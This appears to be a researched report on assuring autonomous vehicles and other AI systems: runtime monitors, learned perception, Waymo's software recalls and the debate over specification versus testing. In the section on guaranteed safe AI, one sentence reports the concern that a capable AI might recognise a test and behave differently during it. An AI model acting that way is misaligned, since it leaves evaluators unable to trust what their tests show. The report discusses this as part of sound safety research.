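There is little public evidence about how common such monitors are. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who build autonomous systems, most often for use in space. They responded between April and June 2019, and only 34 answered the question about monitors.

| What the monitor checks | Share |
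|---|---|
| Whether variables stay within their expected ranges | 29% |
| Whether the system meets its requirements | 21% |
| Whether commands have their intended effect | 16% |

When a monitor found a problem, the most common responses were to notify an operator (30%) or hand control to one (20%). Taking control away from an operator, as Auto GCAS does, made up only 3%. Respondents could choose several answers, and the percentages for all the responses add up to about 100%, so they are probably shares of answers rather than of respondents.

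The survey contains little evidence about guarding learned components, because only 12% of the autonomous components in it used machine learning. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues were surprised by how low this figure was and are repeating the survey. Its results do suggest that the usual monitor was a range check on values the system already had, which is much easier to build than a monitor that has to interpret a street scene.

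### When the monitor relies on learned perception

Auto GCAS works so well partly because the ground does not move and someone has already mapped it. The braking monitor needs to know d, the distance to the obstacle, and a car has to measure that as it drives. If a neural network supplies the measurement, the monitor inherits the network's mistakes. In the example, the monitor would brake fully when the measured distance fell to 18.75 metres (ignoring the delay between checks), with these results:

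| What is wrong | Speed on impact |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No impact |
| The obstacle is 5 metres closer than measured | 7.7 m/s (17 mph) |
| The road is wet, and the car brakes at only 4 m/s² | 8.7 m/s (19 mph) |
| The network does not detect the obstacle | 15 m/s (34 mph) |

In the last row, the monitor would calculate a large margin and never intervene, even though its formula and its code were both correct.

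Bloomfield and Rushby divide monitors according to whether they need learned perception. A monitor that keeps a drone inside a fixed area can get the drone's position from ordinary navigation equipment, but a monitor for a car in traffic generally needs learned perception. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) acknowledges that because perception is difficult without AI, the monitor may have to use AI too. Monitors that check a planned path against Responsibility-Sensitive Safety or traffic law inherit the planner's perception errors if they use the same picture of the surroundings. If a pedestrian is missing from that picture, neither the planner nor the monitor will take the pedestrian into account.

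A death in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows how perception can fail without missing anyone entirely. An Uber test car struck Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce the car's changing classifications of her:

| Time before impact | Classification | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | Radar |
| 5.2 s | Other | Lidar (laser ranging) |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Lidar |
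| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternating between vehicle and other | Lidar |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Lidar |
| 1.5 s | Unknown | Lidar |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Lidar |

Because its classification of the pedestrian kept changing, the software never determined where she was heading. A monitor that checked only for objects directly ahead would also have had little time to react, since she was crossing from the side. To stop comfortably, the car had to predict that she would walk into its path, which requires more information from perception than the distance d.

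The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled this when Uber's computer was driving so that the two systems would not interfere. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported that in Volvo's later simulations, this braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and greatly reduced the speed in the others. A fairly crude monitor would therefore probably have saved her life.

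### Different sensors, different software

One proposed answer is to give the monitor its own sensors or perception software. It can also have an easier task than the main system. A planner must determine whether an object is a cyclist and where the cyclist is looking, but a monitor may need to detect only that something solid is there.

If each of two perception systems misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million. But if just 1% of each system's misses happen in conditions that make both fail, such as heavy rain, they will fail together once in a million, a hundred times as often.

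Bloomfield and Rushby accept that combinations of perception systems are generally more reliable than their parts, but argue that developers cannot feasibly demonstrate that the systems are independent or measure the gain in a particular case. Some situations are difficult for any system, as when another vehicle throws a pedestrian into a car's path. Combining the results is also a problem. Uber's car had cameras, radar and lidar, but its method for reconciling their data contributed to the confusion about what Herzberg was.

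A simple monitor with independent sensors, such as an automatic emergency braking system, can prevent only some kinds of crash. A study cited by Bloomfield and Rushby sorted human drivers' crashes into 37 categories. The American Automobile Association tested existing braking systems and found them somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all effective against collisions with cars crossing at intersections. Unnecessary braking can also cause a collision from behind.

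Nuclear plants reduce crude interventions by adding a layer between normal control and emergency shutdown. In a car, the main system might correctly identify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The emergency monitor, which cannot tell a box from a rock, would brake hard. An intermediate safety system could also treat the box as an unknown object, but change lanes early enough that the emergency monitor never has to act. This arrangement is sensible, but it makes the main system worse at some things because it has to avoid safe manoeuvres that would trigger the layers below it.

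### Narrower operating domains

Engineers can also reduce what the system has to perceive. A shuttle bus on its own fenced track does not need to recognise cyclists. Where the route cannot be changed, Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing the operating domain into small parts, each with its own monitor. A car might use radar and emergency braking in slow traffic, and on a motorway it might use longer-range cameras and slow down earlier. The system then has to recognise which part of the domain the car is in, and engineers have to assure that recognition too. Bloomfield and Rushby think this step could be simple enough to do without AI, but the approach remains a proposal.

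Narrowing the domain may not remove the need for learned perception. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a system that parks a car after the driver gets out. A car park is far easier to drive in than a city, but pedestrians still step out from behind vehicles, and the emergency brake depends on a neural network to detect them.

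The design defines its domain by measurable limits on light, rain, fog, snow and speed. While the car is moving, the software combines these conditions with evidence about the network's training and testing to estimate how likely the network is to work. This estimate is more useful than a fixed judgement made before release, because a detector that is dependable in daylight may be poor in fog.

Setting the limits is harder than measuring the conditions. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance derived example limits automatically from simulations, and some of the resulting rules are strange. In heavy rain and at high speed, they place the car outside its domain when visibility exceeds about 2.6 kilometres and inside it when visibility is worse. Two of the rules, as printed, also contradict each other. For the same light, fog and sun, one excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h, while the other allows speeds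 above 56.64 km/h if there is no more than 1.84 cm of rain an hour. This was only a demonstration, but it shows why a person who understands the sensors needs to review limits that a program has learned.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system could also try to recognise when its perception is likely to be wrong. Neural networks tend to be less reliable on inputs unlike those in their training data, so researchers have developed detectors that flag inputs that look unfamiliar. The car could then slow down or use its fallback.

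An input can be unfamiliar to a learned component in several ways. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a network that reads traffic signs in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its operating domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may contain too few pictures of it. The network may also have failed to learn a third sign despite having enough pictures, because of how the developers set up the training. A check on the operating domain would catch only the Chinese sign, and a check for unusual inputs might catch the first two. Both checks would miss the third sign because it looks familiar, even though the network misreads it.

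Conditions can also change after release. Hodge and colleagues mention a network trained on daytime pictures but used at night, and cameras that blur or work loose as they age. Detectors are well suited to gradual changes like these because they can compare many inputs over time and don't have to classify each one correctly.

Judging whether a single input is unfamiliar is less dependable. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues tested networks trained to estimate how probable a picture is, a seemingly obvious way to detect unfamiliar ones. After training on photographs of animals and vehicles, the networks assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on. Later methods do better on such tests, but a detector that flags house numbers may still fail to flag a pedestrian in an unusual costume.

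Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the car use its current picture of the surroundings to predict what its sensors should detect next, and treat a large error as a warning. If a vehicle that the car has been following disappears, for example, something undetected may be in the way, such as a white lorry against a bright sky. This method could catch mistakes that can't be seen in a single picture. Uber's software would have had several seconds of inconsistent classifications to react to. Bloomfield and Rushby regard the method as a way to improve perception, not as a basis for strong assurance.

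Every detector also has to avoid false alarms. Suppose a car analyses ten pictures a second and its detector wrongly rejects only one in 100,000. The car would still have a false alarm about every 2.8 hours of driving. Passengers might hardly notice if it slowed slightly each time, but stopping in a busy lane that often would be dangerous. Developers can make the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more of the unfamiliar situations it is meant to find.

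## What do Waymo's recalls show about closing edge cases in service?

No set of monitors and detectors will catch every situation, so developers also have to correct faults in cars already carrying passengers. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, the road safety regulator. If the fix is a software update, the filing is called a software recall, even though the cars need not be brought in for repair. Waymo owns its robotaxis and updates them remotely, often before it files.

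Its first three recalls, two of which appear in Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026), concerned objects that its cars hit:

| Filed | Vehicles | What happened | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same pickup truck as it travelled at an angle behind a tow truck | The software mispredicted the movement of the towed vehicle |
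| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole in an alley | The software underestimated the damage that hitting a pole would do |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars had minor crashes with chains, gates and similar barriers | Older software did not reliably avoid them |

The May 2025 recall applied to software released before 7 November 2024, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), so Waymo had a newer version six months before it filed the recall. No later recall concerns these objects, which is weak evidence that the repairs held.

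Most of the later recalls involve errors about where a car may go and when, which are harder to correct. Four questions help to judge whether Waymo closed each case: whether it defined the whole class of situation or only the incidents that drew attention to it, whether it found the cause, whether it checked the fix before relying on it, and whether the failure came back.

### School buses

In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove off too early. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a rule against holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new software, a waiting car could wrongly calculate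 that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move off to clear the path.

The release changed the predictions that the rule used, so reviewing the rule alone would not have revealed the problem. Replaying recorded stops at school buses through the old and new software might have revealed it.

In Waymo's first known case, on 22 September in Atlanta, a car stopped at a side street beside a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report about the incident. Its investigators judged in the *ODI Resume* (2025) that there had probably been similar incidents, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

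Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while analysing why the cars had begun to pass buses more often. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a correction that ranked waiting for a school bus above getting out of another vehicle's way. nuTonomy's engineers wrote this kind of ordering into their rulebooks. Recall 25E084 followed on 10 December and covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault.

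The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted more. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from its lawyers dated 20 November, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that updates were in place. In one of these, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car and while the student was still in the road. Waymo had only begun installing the updates on 5 November and did not finish until 17 November, so the five violations do not prove that the fix failed.

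The clearest failure after the fix happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. The car's software sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

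The software had been right to stop, but the person it relied on as a fallback gave the wrong answer. Waymo's November correction applied to cars that moved off to clear the way, so it could not have prevented this incident. Even if a company removes the cause of the incidents it has studied, its cars can still pass stopped school buses for other reasons. A stricter design would let a remote assistant tell a car to keep waiting, but not to go while the car's cameras still detected flashing lights. However, a car that mistook another light for a bus's signal would then be stuck.

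On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA has withheld the total, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on the regulator's filing.

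Without the total and its dates, "most" is hard to interpret. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine school weeks before the fix was complete, and the query came about 35 school weeks later. If the count runs up to the query, about 80% of the incidents would have come after the fix even if it had no effect, and 56% would have if it had cut the weekly number by two-thirds. But if the count stops in January 2026, when Waymo's answers to the regulator's first questions were due, a majority after the fix would mean that incidents had become more frequent.

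Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Citations are an imperfect measure because somebody has to catch the car, and Waymo's first known case did not lead to one. But the 12 citations in its recall filing all came within about seven weeks, and at that pace Waymo would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and the query. Unless the authorities became less strict, its cars were probably passing far fewer buses by then. If so, the improvement came months after Waymo had declared the remedy complete.

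### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car and kept going. The flood swept the car into a creek (Ferrell, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters*).

The car had detected the danger, so the fault lay in its response. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo defined the defect as slowing but not stopping for a "potentially untraversable flooded lane" on a higher-speed road. Waymo did not explain why this happened. One possible reason is that most water on a road is harmless, and stopping on a fast road can cause a crash. Cars that stop too readily also block traffic. For example, some of Waymo's robotaxis shut down during a power cut in San Francisco, according to CBS News'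 *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

A better rule needs a threshold, such as a water depth above which the car must stop. A car cannot easily measure the depth of muddy water, so engineers may have to combine sensor data with maps of low ground and records of recent rain.

On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Recall 26E026, which covered 3,791 vehicles, listed these limits as an interim remedy. NHTSA acknowledged the recall with the note "Remedy Not Supplied" and required Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

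The limits do not seem to have been enough. CBS News reports that in May Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's robotaxis began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Over the following year they repeatedly drove into lanes that road crews had closed:

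| Date in 2026 | Incidents | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Passed ramp-closure signs and entered a planned construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | 5 | Did the same, also in Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Entered closed freeway lanes |

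The spring figures come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn figures come from Waymo's later filing, as summarised by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

Twelve of the 13 spring incidents happened on two days. Human drivers also make mistakes at road closures, but they differ in what they notice. Cars with identical software are likely to make the same mistake one after another, just as the backup for Britain's flight-planning system failed on the same flight plan as the main computer. Rerouting the other cars after the first one makes a mistake could limit the damage.

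Waymo tried twice to solve the problem before the summer. After the Phoenix incidents, it restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation tracked and responded to closures. After the Bay Area incidents, it restricted freeway driving again until it had found the causes. According to its filing, the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, in which a reasonable aim took priority over a more important one.

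Recall 26E035 covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. It installed the software between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported on 29 July that the return was still under way.

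The failures resumed in the autumn. On 5 November, three robotaxis entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a robotaxi tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, and briefly drove on the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest incidents came after Waymo's corrections and despite an earlier restriction. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide.

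On 19 November Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, and at the end of November it was still working on a remedy. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must give the state evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

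The June recall was too narrow because it covered only construction zones. Police also close a road when they hold back traffic, and they may do it without cones or signs. The November recall is better defined, since it covers closed freeway lanes in general. However, the narrow definition does not explain Burlingame, where the cars entered the kind of construction zone that the June software was supposed to recognise.

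### Police hand signals

On 8 May 2026, one of the police officers directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Cross-traffic then hid the officer from the car, and the intersection looked clear. The car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. This account comes from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of Waymo's filing.

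Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) is a copy of an earlier report by Waymo that probably describes the same crash. The crash happened in Austin while the Waymo was travelling at 8 mph. Nobody was hurt, but both cars needed towing. An officer had directed the other driver into the intersection. Waymo wrote that its car had stopped and proceeded once cross-traffic cleared, but did not mention any signal to stop. Someone who read only this report might think the car had misjudged a gap.

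In temporal logic, the rule for a car at such an intersection is

G (told to stop → (stopped U released))

where "released" means that an officer has waved the car on. The Waymo behaved as if the rule were

G (stop signal in view → stopped)

A car would behave the same under either rule while it could see the officer, so a test with a clear view would not reveal the fault. The correct rule requires the software to remember an instruction when the officer is out of sight. It also needs an exception for an officer who leaves without releasing anyone, or the car would never move.

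Waymo began installing a correction in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Waymo filed recall 26E087 for the whole fleet on 19 November, after discussions with NHTSA about how robotaxis should respond to people directing traffic.

### How the four fixes compare

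| Case | Was the class of situation defined? | Was the cause found? | Was the fix checked? | Did the failure recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | Yes, any bus with flashing red lights or its stop arm out | One cause in 2025, but others remained | Waymo reported "successful validation" without details | Yes, though Waymo reports no citations since March 2026 |
| Flooded roads | Partly, with no stated depth of water | Waymo has not published one | The filing contained no final remedy to check | Apparently, in May 2026 |
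| Closed freeway lanes | Too narrowly in June, better in November | Two causes in June, but the repair was incomplete | Not well enough to prevent the autumn incidents | Yes, 11 times from 1 October |
| Police hand signals | Yes, people directing traffic at an intersection | Yes, the car did not stay stopped once the officer was hidden | Public accounts do not describe any checks | Too early to tell |

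Waymo was better at finding causes than at showing that no others remained. NHTSA's form has a space for describing the cause, but Waymo left it empty in the filings on school buses, floods and freeway construction, although it explained the bus and freeway faults under other headings. The filings contain even less about how Waymo tested its corrections.

A test can also miss the cause of a failure. Austin's school district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars in a parking lot. A school official said two or three more violations followed, according to an article in the records of the Oregon Legislature. Such a test can show whether the cars recognise different buses. To find the original fault, it would also have had to include whatever made the software calculate that the car was in the way, and the January failure depended on an answer from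 someone in another state.

A convincing test of a school bus rule would vary what might make a stopped car move off, such as an approaching ambulance, a driver honking behind it or a wrong answer from a remote assistant. Engineers could run thousands of these combinations in simulation before each release.

### Why Waymo restricts its cars first

Excluding the condition from the operating domain is usually the quickest of the four ways to close a case. Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the San Antonio flood, but took about six months from the hand-signal crash to finish installing new software. Staff can exclude a road by changing a map or a routing rule, without knowing why the cars failed. New driving software requires a diagnosis, a design and tests, and it may introduce new faults, as the August 2025 release did.

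A restriction works best when its boundary is easy to recognise. Freeways are on the map and do not move, so Waymo can keep its cars off them with near certainty. A ban on flooded roads depends on forecasting where water will collect. Avoiding planned roadworks requires accurate information from road authorities, and even a complete list of closures would not include police slowing traffic a minute before a car arrives.

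Pausing freeway trips makes Waymo's service less useful. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas. Passengers there can still order a car, but trips to an airport or across a city may take much longer, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy*. If a trip took 15 minutes by freeway and 35 minutes on ordinary streets, a car making only such trips would complete fewer than half as many in a day without freeways, and some passengers would choose a human driver instead.

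Austin's school district asked Waymo to go further and stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Those periods total more than eight hours a day and include both rush hours. A district representative told FOX 7 Austin that Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*).

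The district had a strong case for some restriction, because the cars were still passing school buses and Waymo could not yet be sure its fix worked. School buses follow planned routes, so Waymo could have asked for the timetables and kept its cars off those streets while buses were due. This would have been harder to set up than a full shutdown and would not have covered buses running late, but it would have left most of the city open.

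Restrictions can also move risk elsewhere. A car barred from the freeway has to pass more pedestrians, cyclists and intersections. The ban is reasonable while the cars are driving into places where people are working on foot, but the added risk on other streets is a reason to treat it as temporary.

### Waymo's argument that recalls are routine

Waymo presents its recalls as a normal part of improving the service. When it announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that high safety standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better" (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Vishay Nihalani, a product manager, told Good Morning America that people should not expect perfection and that the important thing is to learn from each situation.

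There are good reasons to fix edge cases in service. Waymo's overall crash record is much better than that of human drivers on the same streets. Its cars make more than half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), so a situation that arises once in a million trips will occur about every two weeks. No company could find all such situations before release. Waymo can also correct its entire fleet within days or weeks, whereas owners of ordinary cars have to take them to a garage, and some never do. A regulator that treated every recall as a disgrace would encourage companies to hide faults.

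Repeated failures are better evidence of how well Waymo learns from incidents than the number of its recalls. If that learning works, a failure should become much rarer after the company says it has fixed it. This may eventually have happened with school buses, but it did not happen with freeway closures. School buses and roadworks are both common, and any list of requirements for an American driver would include them.

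The lack of collisions in the school-bus and freeway incidents is only partly reassuring. Waymo pointed out in its school-bus filing that a car's sensors and software for avoiding people still worked while it passed a bus. That lowers the risk, but the law makes drivers wait because a child may run out from behind the bus too late for even an alert driver to stop. Nihalani conceded that "just operating safely isn't enough" and that the cars must also follow the rules.

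Waymo calls its recalls voluntary, which is true in the sense that NHTSA did not order them. But in November 2025, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it planned to recall the school-bus software. Waymo's safety board decided to do so about a week later.

EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports that Waymo has also said it supports further talks about how recalls should work for software that changes over time. The present procedure suits a part that a garage replaces once, but Waymo had been able to change its software for almost a year by the time NHTSA questioned the school-bus remedy. A more useful filing would state the failure rate per million miles before the fix and require Waymo to report the same figure at intervals afterwards. With those figures for freeway closures, the state might have been able to act before three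 more cars drove into the roadworks at Burlingame.

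## Does dependable autonomy require behaviour that can be specified?

Waymo's crash record suggests that dependable autonomy does not require a complete specification. Its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, although nobody has written down everything the cars should do. But specification still seems to matter, because Waymo has had to issue recalls after its cars repeatedly broke rules that can be stated in one sentence, and regulators could identify those failures only because the rules existed.

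The most developed case for specification comes from Bloomfield and Rushby. It has four steps:

1. Some systems must fail so rarely that no feasible amount of testing can demonstrate it.
2. The rest of the confidence has to come from understanding how the system works and why it is safe.
3. Engineers do not understand learned components well enough for that.
4. A system with learned components therefore needs runtime monitors that engineers do understand, and that can stop the learned parts from doing harm.

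Dependable autonomy requires only some of a system's behaviour to be specified. For a survey drone flown by a learned pilot, engineers have to specify which airspace the drone must stay in and what the monitor should do at its boundary, but not how the pilot should fly. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the aim as "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI".

### How well the argument holds up

Whether testing can be enough depends on how rarely the system must fail. Bloomfield and Rushby use four rough levels of assurance, which they admit are speculative. The rule of three divided by the rate gives the test each would need:

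| Assurance | Failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 copies running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| Modest | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4 months |
| Strong | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342 years |
| Exceptional | 10⁻¹² | 3 trillion | 342,000 years |

They would ask for strong assurance against fatal accidents in aircraft and cars, and exceptional assurance for any AI that might threaten humanity.

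At an assumed average of 20 mph, Waymo's 271 million miles took about 13.6 million hours. Its cars had three crashes with serious injuries in that time, or about two per 10 million hours. Even allowing for chance, the true rate is probably below one per million hours. A measured record can therefore support more than modest assurance, but Waymo collected most of this one while carrying passengers. The claim that testing falls short is sound for airliners and for cars that must be shown to be safe before they carry anyone, but it is much weaker for a large fleet already in service if the standard is a human driver.

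At least for verification, aviation supports the claim that the remaining confidence should come from understanding. Bloomfield and Rushby point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that the industry has avoided accidents caused by verification failures mainly through code reviews, automated code analysis and tests. Its remaining problem is faulty requirements, as the 737 MAX showed.

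Human drivers are a counterexample to the claim that dependable autonomy requires behaviour that can be specified. Nobody can inspect a learner's brain, but a short test is enough for a licence because examiners already know a great deal about people in general, including that they fear injury and that someone who stops for one child will stop for another. Examiners can't assume the same of a neural network. People's mistakes are also fairly independent, whereas Waymo's cars drove into the same closed freeway lanes one after another.

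The claim that engineers cannot understand learned components holds for only some of them. Engineers have proved useful properties of the small ACAS Xu networks, but Nolte and colleagues note that the largest models have trillions of interacting parameters. In a conventional controller, an engineer can find the variable that holds the speed. In a large learned model, the link between internal values and physical quantities is often indirect, so engineers have to study the model's failures mostly by testing, according to *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026). Researchers have matched some clusters of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, though Bloomfield and Rushby consider this still some way from what assurance needs. Of the four steps, research is most likely to overturn this one.

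Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a monitor for a car in traffic generally needs learned perception too, which weakens the call for monitors. They compare several arrangements of learned components and monitors, and count a system as assured only if it includes a conventionally engineered backup, such as emergency braking that works without a neural network. Even that backup leaves many hazards unaddressed. For example, San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis obstructed emergency crews, and emergency braking would not have helped.

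The argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that anyone can yet show that a city robotaxi meets the aviation target. It does not lead to a design that would meet the target. The robotaxi could still be much safer than a human driver.

### Improving the learned component itself

Many developers put most of their effort into improving the learned component's data, training, testing and internal safeguards. The best reason to do so is that a monitor usually acts at the last moment. If the network detects a pedestrian two seconds earlier, the car can slow down gently and the monitor never has to act.

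This approach also uses specifications, in the form of requirements on data. In their example of a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars, Nolte and colleagues find that nobody had specified how the car should treat areas it cannot see into. One result is a new requirement that the training data include labelled examples of such areas. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, calls for requirements of this kind. However, it assumes that the manufacturer has already worked out what the whole car must do, and Nolte and colleagues complain that it does not explain how to connect those requirements to a network's performance.

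Wayve, a British company, relies more heavily on learning. In *Reimagining an Autonomous Vehicle* (2021), Jeffrey Hawke, Alex Kendall and colleagues at Wayve argued for replacing the usual chain of hand-designed parts with software that learns to drive from data. Such software could apply what it has learned to a new city, where a team writing rules by hand would have to add more. Wayve tests its software partly in driving scenes generated by its GAIA models, which also learn from recorded driving. The models can vary a scene in far more ways than a test track can, but they may be wrong about the same events that are rare in the driving software's training data.

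If a network converts camera images directly into a path, it may never produce a statement such as "the bus's stop arm is out" for a monitor to check. Nvidia, which also develops end-to-end learned driving, safeguards the learned system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA by running a conventionally engineered driving system alongside it. This is close to what Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and it suggests that a developer can commit to end-to-end learning without relying on it alone.

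Bloomfield and Rushby welcome efforts to improve learned components, but say that these efforts do not amount to assurance because they do not justify a limit on how often the components will fail.

### Judging by results

People can also accept a system because it has a better record than what it would replace. The United States has about 40,000 road deaths a year. If driverless cars could cover a tenth of the mileage with 80% fewer deaths, each year of waiting for a better theory of neural networks would mean about 3,200 more deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by RAND's Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, modelled this choice and found that allowing driverless cars on the road when they were 10% safer than human drivers usually saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

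Waymo bases its safety argument on more than mileage. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), by Francesca Favarò and colleagues at Waymo, divides hazards into those that come from the car's hardware and software architecture, its driving behaviour and the running of the service. One of Waymo's tests of driving behaviour uses a computer model of a human driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. Waymo simulated real fatal crashes, replacing a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake with either this model or its own software. The model avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75%.

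That comparison with an attentive driver is a kind of specification, because engineers can check behaviour against it without writing a rule for each situation. It works well for braking and swerving, where a simulator can calculate what such a driver would achieve, but it is little use for deciding what a police officer's wave means. Waymo built both the driver model and the simulation, so the result deserves less weight than the crash record.

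Relying on an autonomous system's results requires an existing standard to compare them with and a public willing to accept some accidents while the evidence builds up. These conditions hold for driving, where human drivers set the standard and people already accept some crashes, but would not hold for a new type of reactor controlled by a neural network.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want much stronger evidence than any record can provide. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

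- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the world model

A world model of the train would state mathematically the assumption that nobody is caught when the door circuit reads "locked". The proof could then cover the passenger's safety as well as the door circuit, but only if the model included the possibility of a drawstring getting caught in the doors.

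Dalrymple and colleagues accept an upper limit on the probability of harm as a guarantee, and their world model can represent several possible versions of events. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures helped to reduce the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

They also argue that testing depends on future conditions resembling the test. For example, other drivers might become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them, and a capable AI might recognise a test and behave differently during it. If anything, they overstate what testing shows. They say that a car that drives a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles, but a car that fails once in a million miles on average would have a 37% chance of driving that far without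 a failure.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues "speculative". They divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps and find only three in the proposal: describing the environment, writing the safety requirements and verifying the system. The missing steps include searching for hazards, checking that the requirements deal with them, and assembling the overall argument. The criticism is serious because these are the steps where aviation still goes wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications are hard to write and suggest using several at once or learning them, but a learned specification would itself need validation.

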